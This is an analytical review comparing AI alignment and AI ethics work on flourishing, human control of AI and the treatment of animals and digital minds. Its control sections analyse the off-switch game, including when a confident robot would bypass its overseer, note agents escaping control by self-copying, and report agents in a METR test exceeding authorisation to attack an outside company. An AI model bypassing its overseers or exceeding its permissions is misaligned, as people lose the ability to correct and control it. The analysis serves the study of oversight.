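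There is also a practical risk that an AI system will encounter these arguments after training and change its values in response. Developers could train it to accept the good ones, such as an argument that prejudice against outsiders is a leftover of tribal life. But it might apply the same reasoning too broadly and conclude that people should not care more about their friends and families than about strangers. Hiding the arguments would probably fail, because a capable system could find them online or work them out for itself.

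### Flourishing as a goal for AI

Much alignment research avoids the question of what is good for people by concentrating on preventing harm. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think that preventing harm is necessary but not enough. They want AI systems that remain safe and actively support human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users and communities decide for themselves. They compare this change to one in psychology, which long concentrated on mental illness and later began to study what makes a life go well.

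A chatbot can refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users or do their thinking for them. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that developers could add examples of good advice to the training data as well as removing bad ones, and reward honesty separately from helpfulness. They also suggest that a system could remember a user's long-term goals, and that researchers could test whether someone who completed a task with the system's help can later do it alone. Most existing tests of flourishing, however, examine a model's answer to a single question, so these proposals are a research programme, with little evidence so far that such systems improve anyone's life.

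People have disagreed about what flourishing is for more than two thousand years. Some identify it with pleasure, others with satisfied desires, virtue, or goods such as friendship and knowledge that are valuable whether or not anyone wants them. Laukkonen and colleagues don't choose among these views and expect the elements to reinforce one another. They often will, but when a dying man asks whether his estranged son has forgiven him, whoever answers may have to choose between comforting him and telling him the truth.

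The obvious danger is paternalism. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that users should choose the guidance they receive. A man trying to stop drinking might tell his assistant to hold him to his plan. If he asks at midnight for the nearest open bar, the assistant reminds him of the plan, and nobody has imposed anything on him because he asked for the reminder. This is a good answer for people who have made such a choice, but most users never change a default setting, so the company's idea of flourishing would usually apply. And if the man insists at midnight that he has changed his mind, the assistant must still decide which of his wishes to follow.

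Laukkonen and colleagues admit that no conception of flourishing is culturally neutral and that some people will find any conception harmful. They also warn that AI systems will tend to serve the preferences of the rich and powerful unless designers prevent it. They reject central control of the kind found in China, where the law requires generative AI to reflect "core socialist values". Instead, they want many institutions and communities to adapt models to their own traditions. But a community and its members can disagree. If a religious community sets up an assistant that discourages girls from going to university, and a girl there asks it for help with her application, the assistant cannot follow both the community's idea of flourishing and hers.

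These difficulties are a reason against letting one company or government decide what a good life is. They do not justify going back to preventing harm alone, because that also requires a view of what is good for people. For example, an assistant that refused to help the girl so that she would not lose her faith would be preventing what her community regards as harm.

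## The argument over keeping humans in control

Keeping humans in control is a separate aim from benefiting them, because an AI system could make people better off while making their decisions for them. Alignment researchers mostly study how to build a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Researchers in AI ethics and law mostly ask whether the people assigned to oversee a system can do the job, and who is responsible for the result. The comparison here is with alignment specifically, rather than AI safety as a whole.

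### The off-switch game

Bostrom argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when such a machine would not disable its off switch.

In their game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for a particular human. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for her. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

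Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot waits for her decision, and she knows which case she is in, she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is higher than either alternative.

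Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses in her own interest, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

But people make mistakes. If this human chooses wrongly one time in five, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still the best option. Waiting is no longer the best option when the robot is 95% sure that the action is good.

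| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

With the fallible human, waiting is best only while the probability is between one third and eight ninths. The robot does better to switch itself off below that range and to act without asking above it.

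In the paper's own version, the human errs more often when less is at stake, and the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next-best option is then:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, E[π′] is the average of π′, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is uncertain and the human can tell good actions from bad ones, and less attractive when the robot has a strong opinion and she often overrules it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

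Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what its owner wants, because such a robot is not much use to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The robot in this game defers because it expects the human to choose better than it would, not because she has a right to decide. Once it trusts its own judgement more than hers, she loses control. She benefits if its estimate is right, but a robot that is confident and wrong will also bypass her. The game also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit her, which researchers who fear a takeover doubt. It is best read as showing why a well-meaning machine might accept correction and how easily it could lose that reason.

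It also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant does not. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and it knows which. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

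| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The two do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the code for version 1.0 without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly, and asks only about the code for version 2.0, which might crash her computer. So even when the human is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her aims, the best policy can include acting without asking her.

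If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or letting the two communicate a limited amount, sometimes makes the assistant defer less, although it never makes the expected result worse.

### Meaningful human control and the law

The usual term in AI ethics is "meaningful human control", which became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers have signed a letter calling for a ban on weapons beyond such control. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns wanted the same principle to guide the use of AI in general. Adewumi and colleagues agree, and they cite both existential risk and racial bias as reasons for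 human oversight, so the demand can appeal to people in both alignment and ethics.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, "tracking" and "tracing". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes tracking as the requirement that a system's behaviour respond to people's reasons, and tracing as the requirement that the behaviour be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A system that runs by itself and lets people intervene only in an emergency fails the tracking condition. A company fails the tracing condition if the manager it names as responsible neither understands the system nor can change it.

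On this view, an off switch is therefore not enough. The off-switch game includes something like tracking, because the robot waits for the human's decision and she decides for her own reasons, but it lacks tracing because nobody has to answer for a bad result.

European law requires human involvement in two main ways. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 14 of the AI Act is stricter and requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

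*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that an official must have discretion to depart from the machine's advice, and seven required "meaningful" human input. An agency can easily evade the first kind by having an employee approve every result without looking. None of the last seven defines "meaningful" precisely, though they suggest that overseers should be able to disagree with the system, understand it, and consider other information.

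### Whether people can oversee machines

Green's main objection is that these policies assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. He found that people generally do this badly. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges depart from risk scores quite often, but frequently to detain people whose scores supported release, and they are often harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining how an algorithm reached its result can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

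Human oversight is difficult partly because agencies usually adopt a system that outperforms their staff in some respect, then ask the same staff to check its work. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called such problems the "ironies of automation". As a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice and are less prepared to step in when it fails.

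Green also thinks that human oversight gives agencies a false sense of security and shifts blame to lower-level staff. Detroit police arrested a black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and disciplined the detective, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green observes that a score has no purpose if it cannot change any decision.

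Green's argument is weaker where it treats departures from an algorithm as mistakes. A judge may have legitimate reasons that a risk score leaves out, and a person may have a claim to a human decision even if a machine would be slightly more accurate. Some people also oversee algorithms well. Green cites a study in which staff at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline overrode many of the screening tool's errors.

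Later evidence supports him in part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. But the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers thirteen studies, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their real work, and the other studies with this design found much weaker bias than the rest. Many of the other participants were online workers who had no stake in the result and were paid to be quick. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, but experiments on people with no stake in the result may exaggerate how badly professionals oversee machines.

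Most of this research concerns systems that give one recommendation at a time. AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, give an overseer much more to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but still passed the automatic checks. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

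Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants fixed half the hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one in 11 when a task without defects came in between. If larger studies confirm this, a visible failure makes people careful only briefly. Participants improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier code had done, so feedback may help. Most were intermediate programmers in a laboratory. Professionals responsible for the code might check it more carefully, or they might check it less because real agents may fail less often than this one did.

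These results can be used in the off-switch game. Suppose an overseer catches bad actions as often as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed hidden defects (39%), and never stops a good one. With the original odds, waiting for her is worth about 1.2, which is well below the 6 with a perfect overseer but still better than acting without her (−2) or shutting down (0). The robot has a reason to bypass an overseer who often stops good actions, as judges do when they detain people who could safely go free, but not a careless one who approves almost everything.

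A careless overseer does more damage earlier, when an organisation decides whether to use the system. If the bad outcome is worth −40 instead of −20, a perfect overseer still makes the system worth +6, but one who catches only 39% of bad actions makes it worth about −3.7. An agency that assumed perfect oversight would adopt the system although it would be better off without it, which is an example of the false security Green describes.

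In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve. Experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes the tests. Over time, people who hand over their work lose the skills they need to check it. Companies may then train new models on users' approvals, so poor oversight could also shape the next system.

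Margaret Mitchell was one of the four critics who answered the pause letter in 2023, and she and her co-authors call this last problem "alignment-relevant". Their position paper combines studies from several settings, but few of those studies followed overseers of agents over a long period. Its practical proposals are easy to try, though. Developers could make users stop and think before important steps, and employers could rotate overseers and have them regularly do the work themselves.

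Legal duties may be hard to meet even with such help. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises governance frameworks, including the AI Act, for assuming that people can oversee agents and not examining how they would do it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that kill switches and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible, and that close supervision can be so burdensome that the agent is no longer worth using. The off-switch game leaves out this burden because it treats asking the human as effortless. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory, likewise concludes that agents require more than a human in the loop, partly because a small mistake can spread through many connected systems before anyone notices.

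Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the plan. This moves the main decision from an official handling a single case to an earlier stage, when people can still reject the whole system. It would not detect a hidden defect during use, so a hospital or bank would still need someone to monitor the system after approval.

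### Control by whom

The human in the off-switch game is one person with one set of preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this person could represent all of humanity, but in practice a company, a government or an army would control the switch. The safety of a system that always accepts correction from whoever is in charge therefore depends on that person's intentions.

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Obedient machines would have stormed it, so according to this argument, solving the technical problem of control could make tyranny easier by removing the need for human cooperation.

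A partial answer is to separate obeying orders from accepting shutdown. A system could refuse to help plotters attack a parliament and still let its operators turn it off. But corrigibility usually includes letting people modify the system too, so plotters who control it could retrain it to comply. The safeguard then has to come from outside the system, through laws about who may change it, and through courts, legislatures or several independent key-holders who can enforce them.

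The two fields need each other's work to keep humans in control. Raji and Dobbe want the people affected by a system to have influence over its developer, but that influence achieves little if the developer cannot control the system. And a developer with perfect technical control may have no reason to listen to anyone else.

### Losing influence without a revolt

People could also lose control without any machine resisting them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI systems took over most of this work, these institutions would need people less and could gradually stop serving their interests.

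People could hand control to AI systems through a series of steps that are each voluntary and sensible. A company that let AI systems make its purchasing decisions would undercut one that waited for human managers, and a ministry that used them to draft rules would work faster than one that did not. Some states that live on oil revenue already show what can happen when a government does not depend on its citizens' work and taxes. An off switch is little protection against this process, because no single system may ever do something that calls for it, and by the end a country might depend on the systems too much to turn them off.

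The argument depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that AI will replace nearly all human labour. If people were still needed for important work, they could bargain. The second is that votes and property rights alone will not preserve human influence. Pensioners in most rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections are secure only while the people who run and protect them have some power of their own. That is plausible, but they have no example of a society where it has been tested.

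This version of the danger is closer to AI ethics than Bostrom's because it concerns institutions and unequal power, and small examples already exist. When staff at a welfare office approve whatever the algorithm recommends, they still hold their posts but no longer decide much. Such cases do not show that the process will continue to the end Kulveit and colleagues describe, but someone can oppose this practice in a welfare office without settling that question.

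### What ants could ask of humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a different problem. People may be unable to control a far more intelligent system, even one willing to be controlled, because they cannot understand the choices it faces. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could imagine, so Conitzer reverses the roles. He imagines humans who do what ants want, in terms of the ants' own concepts, and writes short memoirs for these humans.

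In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but do nothing else. When a disease kills the colonies, the humans don't know what to do because they have never studied anything. In the second, the humans have more freedom and enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them near the colonies to spear. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain to them what an anteater farm is.

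The next three memoirs restrict the humans in other ways. In one, the humans may study in their spare time but act only as before. In another, they may inform the ants but not intervene. In the third, they may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they can steer an infected ant away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal drug. Each restriction that keeps the humans within the ants' understanding also prevents them from stopping the fungus.

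The last two memoirs remove that limit. In one, humans treat the anthill as sacred and otherwise do as they like, so they fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to protecting ants on Earth. In the other, a council debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them travelling at nearly the speed of light. These ants may be well cared for, but they are not in control. Humans could similarly get the benefit part of the shared aim without the control part.

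The thought experiment applies only to a system as far above people as people are above ants, so it does not show that keeping control of AI is impossible. Conitzer accepts that researchers may have more modest systems in mind, which could still be dangerous. People, unlike ants, can also ask for an explanation. A patient who could never have discovered a drug can still understand that it will probably cure him and may damage his kidneys. People might oversee a superior system in much the same way, by its effects, as long as they can understand those effects. Conitzer leaves aside whether such a system should serve anyone at all, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disputes for AI systems that are persons.

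His argument also bears on the off-switch game. Garber and colleagues proved that a machine that knows everything its human knows, and much more, has no reason to defer to her. To keep the final say over such a machine, people must either build it to accept their decisions even when it could choose better, or not build it.

### Who is behind the machine

Some critics reject the idea of AI escaping human control. They argue that software has no will of its own and that particular companies and governments direct its development. In their view, describing a machine as out of control treats a product as a person and draws attention away from the executives who chose to build it, the investors who paid for it and the officials who allowed it. They therefore see control as a political problem that better algorithms cannot solve.

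The critics are right that someone is responsible. A company decides what an agent may access, how long it runs unattended, and how much testing it gets before release. Talk of "losing control" can make these decisions sound like events that nobody chose. The 2023 pause letter partly avoided this mistake, since its signers blamed a race between laboratories and did not trust the laboratories' leaders to decide.

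But the people responsible for starting something cannot always stop it. In 1935, scientists working for the Queensland sugar industry released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. Although it is clear who released the toads, nobody has been able to get rid of them. A software agent could also escape its operators' control without having a will of its own, by acting faster than they could follow or copying itself somewhere they could not reach.

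In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported that AI agents undergoing a security test had gone beyond what they were authorised to do and attacked an outside company. Until then, people in both camps could treat loss of control as a future harm, to be weighed against present harms such as biased hiring or wrongful arrest. An agent that breaks into a company's computers harms people now, and those people never agreed to the test. It raises the same questions about responsibility and consent that AI ethics researchers ask about a hiring tool.

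The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. Agents can exceed their permissions without seeking power or being able to resist being shut down. Someone who in 2025 thought a takeover very unlikely could reasonably still think so. But that person now has the same kind of reason to support research on keeping agents within their permissions as to support better car brakes. Alignment researchers now have a case in which the first questions were who had given the agents access, who was watching them, and who would pay for the damage.

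## How animals, nature and AI systems figure in guidelines and model tests

People in AI alignment and AI ethics write mostly about how AI affects humans. Researchers have tried to measure how much animals, nature and AI systems are left out, at first by counting what AI ethics papers and guidelines cover and more recently by testing language models. The tests show how companies' models behave, so they are only indirect evidence about either field.

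### Papers and guidelines

In 2021 Andrea Owe and Seth Baum surveyed AI ethics research, statements of principles and a selection of AI projects for moral consideration of nonhumans, which means valuing them for their own sake and not just for their use to people. They found little, and most of it was research on whether AI systems could have moral status. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) included a summary of the survey in a report of about 300 pages on the state of the field. No other title in the report's contents refers to animals or nonhumans.

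When Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues wrote *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022), they knew of only five AI ethics papers that argued for taking animals into account. One was Owe and Baum's survey. Another, by Soenke Ziesche, was really about alignment, since he wanted AI to follow the values of animals as well as those of people. A third, by Oliver Bendel, was about how autonomous machines should protect the animals they encounter. The other two came from the same four researchers who wrote *Speciesist bias in AI*. They gave the figure to the best of their knowledge, without basing it on a systematic search.

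Hagendorff and colleagues thought that even the two lines of research that seemed to be exceptions were usually concerned with humans in the end. Work on AI's environmental impact tends to treat people as the ultimate beneficiaries of a healthy environment. Some researchers who study the treatment of AI systems borrow Kant's argument about cruelty to animals, and argue that someone who abuses a voice assistant may become crueller to people.

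Nobody seems to have repeated the count, but it is out of date. By September 2026 there were at least seven tests of how language models treat animals or digital minds. The number of people working on these tests has grown more slowly, since Jasmine Brazilek worked on at least four of the seven and Arturs Kaņepājs on three. The closest recent evidence on nature is Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's labelling of ethics papers, in which environmental harms were rare.

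Official guidelines have begun to mention animals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable models comply with the AI Act. Its objectives, reproduced in Alexander Zacherl's online edition, include promoting "human-centric" AI and protecting the environment. According to *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), the code also lists risk to non-human welfare as a systemic risk, making it one of the first major AI governance documents to mention the subject.

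That description may overstate the commitment. METR has published an example *safety security framework* (2025) for developers, based mainly on the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). It lists risks to non-human welfare, critical infrastructure and freedom of expression among its examples of risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. Animals are thus included under categories about people. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which the code quotes, uses the same categories.

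The code's rules on reporting serious incidents are more specific. A developer has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, ten days to report a person's death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment. The rules don't list harm to animals separately. A developer would have to report the environmental damage if its model helped someone poison a river, but it might not have to report that its model gave thousands of farmers advice that made their hens suffer.

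Developers also publish principles for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists the interests of non-human moral patients (beings whose interests count for their own sake) among the many things Claude should weigh. It also treats Claude's own moral status as an open question. Such documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, and the models may behave differently.

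### What models say about animals

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. In a 2022 study, Hagendorff and colleagues introduced the term "speciesist bias" for AI and looked for examples in image recognition, language models and recommender systems. They mostly compared farmed animals with companion animals, because people treat pigs and dogs very differently despite their similar capacities. *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (2024) proposed scoring language models on how much they consider animals, with possible uses in veterinary medicine and on farms.

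The SpeciesismBench test measures whether models recognise speciesist statements and whether they condemn them. For *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,003 first-person statements about 44 kinds of animal, and three people checked them. In a typical statement, the speaker loves a new pigskin jacket because it is so soft. The researchers asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur most often (49%) and for meat least often (28%).

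Jotautaitė and colleagues conclude that models recognise speciesism but rarely object to it. Their test is weak evidence of recognition, because all 1,003 statements were speciesist by the researchers' definition, and a model that labelled everything speciesist would have scored 100%. The 34% condemnation rate is also hard to interpret without a human comparison, which the researchers did not collect. Most people eat meat, and they might condemn even fewer of the statements than the models did. Newer models were not consistently stricter. Llama 3.3 70B condemned about half of the statements, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet condemned 19%, fewer than the version before it.

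The researchers also gave seven models three sets of questions that psychologists had already used in studies of Americans, so the models' answers could be compared with people's.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| How far do you agree with speciesist claims? (1 to 7, where 7 is most speciesist) | 3.6 | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Would you save one human or up to 100 dogs or pigs from a sinking boat? | Adults favoured humans, and children did so less | Nearly always the human |
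| Who should get the only medicine, a human or a chimpanzee with equal mental capacities? | The human | No preference |
| Who should get it if the chimpanzee has greater capacities? | The human | Five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee |

The same models therefore look less speciesist than people in three rows and more speciesist in the other. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give weight to mental capacity, not to species as such. In the boat question, a model could assume that the human has greater capacities, whereas the medicine question specifies them. But specifying capacities also emphasises them, and a model might give weight to whatever feature a question emphasises. The agreement scale was probably in the models' training data, so they could have learned which answers sound enlightened.

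The researchers also asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models went along with the sentence 59% of the time on average when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. This is better evidence of inconsistency than the boat question, because it doesn't depend on how much animals matter compared with people. A defender of the models could still say that someone who asks how to butcher a pig is usually a cook, while someone who asks how to butcher a dog is more likely to be planning something cruel or illegal.

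Other tests use more realistic questions. AnimalHarmBench, published by Kaņepājs and colleagues in 2025, takes some of its questions from Reddit and has another model grade the answers for harm to animals. MANTA, from 2026, uses ordinary requests in which an animal's welfare is at stake but not mentioned, to see whether the model raises the issue unprompted. The tester then argues with the model for three rounds to see whether it holds its position.

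### What agents do when they can buy things

A model's answers may not predict what it does when it can act. Brazilek and colleagues tested this by having ten models work as travel agents that could search for experiences and buy tickets. In one scenario, a customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and say nothing about animals. Two of the seven options the agent found involved fighting bulls, and the other five, including a flamenco show, did not. The researchers ran each model 156 times across 13 such scenarios, varying the prices, ratings and order of the options.

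An agent choosing at random would have avoided harmful options 65% of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided them 19% of the time.

The comparison with chance makes these results look worse than they are. Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made a harmful option the best match for each request, so a human travel agent with no opinion on bullfighting would probably also score below 65%. They acknowledge this and plan to find out what human agents would book. They also counted a run as considerate if the agent bought nothing. Some models failed to complete a purchase in up to 13% of runs, so part of their score may reflect trouble with the booking tools.

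In the second half of the experiment, the researchers changed the agent's instructions so that it worked for a company that favoured experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, without naming any activity to avoid. Every model then avoided harmful options more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points and by 48 on average. Most of the models could evidently tell which options were harmful but did not act on it until the company expressed a preference. An agent that books the bullfight is aligned by the standard that Jha and colleagues call task reliability, since it gives the customer what he asked for. Someone who objects must appeal to a wider social standard that includes animals.

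Brazilek and colleagues recommend treating a score well below 100% as evidence that a model creates a risk to non-human welfare, and they propose using the test to assess systemic risk under the EU code. This goes further than the legal definition, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk in the bullfight example is not specific to those models, because a keyword search engine would also send the customer to the bullfight. *HarvestBench* (2026) addresses a harder question, whether agents will give something up to avoid killing animals.

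### What a low score can mean

A model may score low because it has copied human opinion accurately, because of how its developers trained it, or because the test is flawed. Human opinion probably explains much of the low scoring. The models tolerate meat more than fur, which matches Western custom. In the travel test, they avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Brazilek and colleagues used web searches, news articles and Wikipedia to measure what share of the public discussion of each activity was about animal welfare. The larger that share, the more often the models avoided the activity (a rank correlation of 0.58). With only 13 activities, two or three unusual ones could have a large effect on this result.

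*Assert, don't describe* (2026) gives more direct support from an experiment with training data. Researchers trained a small Llama model on pairs of passages about animal welfare. The passages in each pair differed in one feature of their wording. Nine of the ten features tested changed the position the model took in later answers. A model can therefore pick up a stance from how people write about animals as well as from the facts they report.

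Hagendorff and colleagues accept that a system biased against farmed animals reflects what most people think and do, but argue that this doesn't necessarily justify the bias. They point out that developers don't leave racism or sexism in a model on those grounds, and they distinguish modelling the world as it is from modelling it as it should be. Their argument holds only if the moral case for animals is sound. In image recognition, however, correcting the bias can make a system more accurate. For example, if most training photographs of pigs show them in meadows, the system learns a false picture of how most pigs live.

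The models chose the human in the sinking-boat questions more consistently than people did, so copying doesn't explain everything. Training may also be a cause. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a Llama model on about 3,000 invented documents, such as institutional reports, that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. They tested it with ANIMA, a set of 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management. Another model graded each answer pass or fail on up to 13 aspects of moral reasoning. The model trained on documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and compassionate answers.

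The difference may come more from the quantity of the training data than from its form, because the first model saw about 27 times as much relevant text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may have given higher grades to phrases like its own. More importantly, the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 examples about unrelated subjects, which suggests that a model can stop showing concern for animals without any developer deciding that animals don't matter.

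*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that models kept more of their concern for animals when later trained on computer code than when later trained on helpful answers, in every language the researchers tried. Training for helpfulness also lowered English scores by 25.5 percentage points on MORU, a test of moral reasoning about humans and digital minds, but this effect disappeared when the test included questions in Malay and Hindi.

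To separate the effects of copying from those of training, researchers could ask the same questions of people, of a model before its developers trained it to be safe and helpful, and of the same model afterwards. If the model's answers resembled people's before this training but not after, the training would be the likely cause of the difference.

### Safety training and the minds of others

An experiment from July 2026 covers part of that comparison. Developers train chatbots not to claim to be conscious, because such claims can reinforce some users' delusions or lead people to trust a chatbot too much. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked whether this training also affects how models attribute minds to animals and objects. They asked three small open models, Llama-3-8B and two versions of Gemma 2,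 questions such as how much a cheetah experiences emotions. The models answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and 500 Americans had answered the same questions in 2023.

The researchers then altered the models in two ways. In one version they suppressed the internal signal that makes a model refuse harmful requests, as a rough way of undoing its safety training. In the other they steered the model's description of itself. They recorded the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, for text that affirms consciousness and for text that denies it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. While the model was answering, they added a multiple of v to its activity x:

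x′ = x + cv

Here c sets the strength of the steering. A steered model tends to report that it is conscious.

| What the models rated | People | Unaltered models | Refusal suppressed | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Natural things, such as the ocean | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Technology, such as cars | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
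| Humans | not asked | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |
| The model itself | not asked | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |

On average, the unaltered models rated chatbots, natural things and technology nearly the same as people did, but rated animals more than two points lower. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models human-centred in their understanding of minds. They see this as some confirmation of a 2025 argument by Tse and colleagues that the main alignment methods take no account of animals.

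The models behind these averages differed widely. Llama rated animals at 6.23, almost exactly as people did, but rated chatbots at 5.65, more than twice as high as people did. The two Gemma models rated animals at about 3, and chatbots, natural things and technology below 1. The average for animals is therefore lower than people's entirely because of the Gemma models. The average for technology is close to people's only because Llama rated it far higher than people did and the Gemma models rated it lower. Three small models, two of them from the same family, are not enough to show what safety training does in general.

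Steering also did not make the models' view of minds more like people's overall. People rated animals more than four points above technology, but the steered models rated them less than one point above it. Steering moved the models' ratings closer to people's for animals but much further away for cars and the ocean. The paper's title better fits another result, that steering brought the models' answers to 95 survey questions on subjects such as religion, values and happiness closer to Americans' answers.

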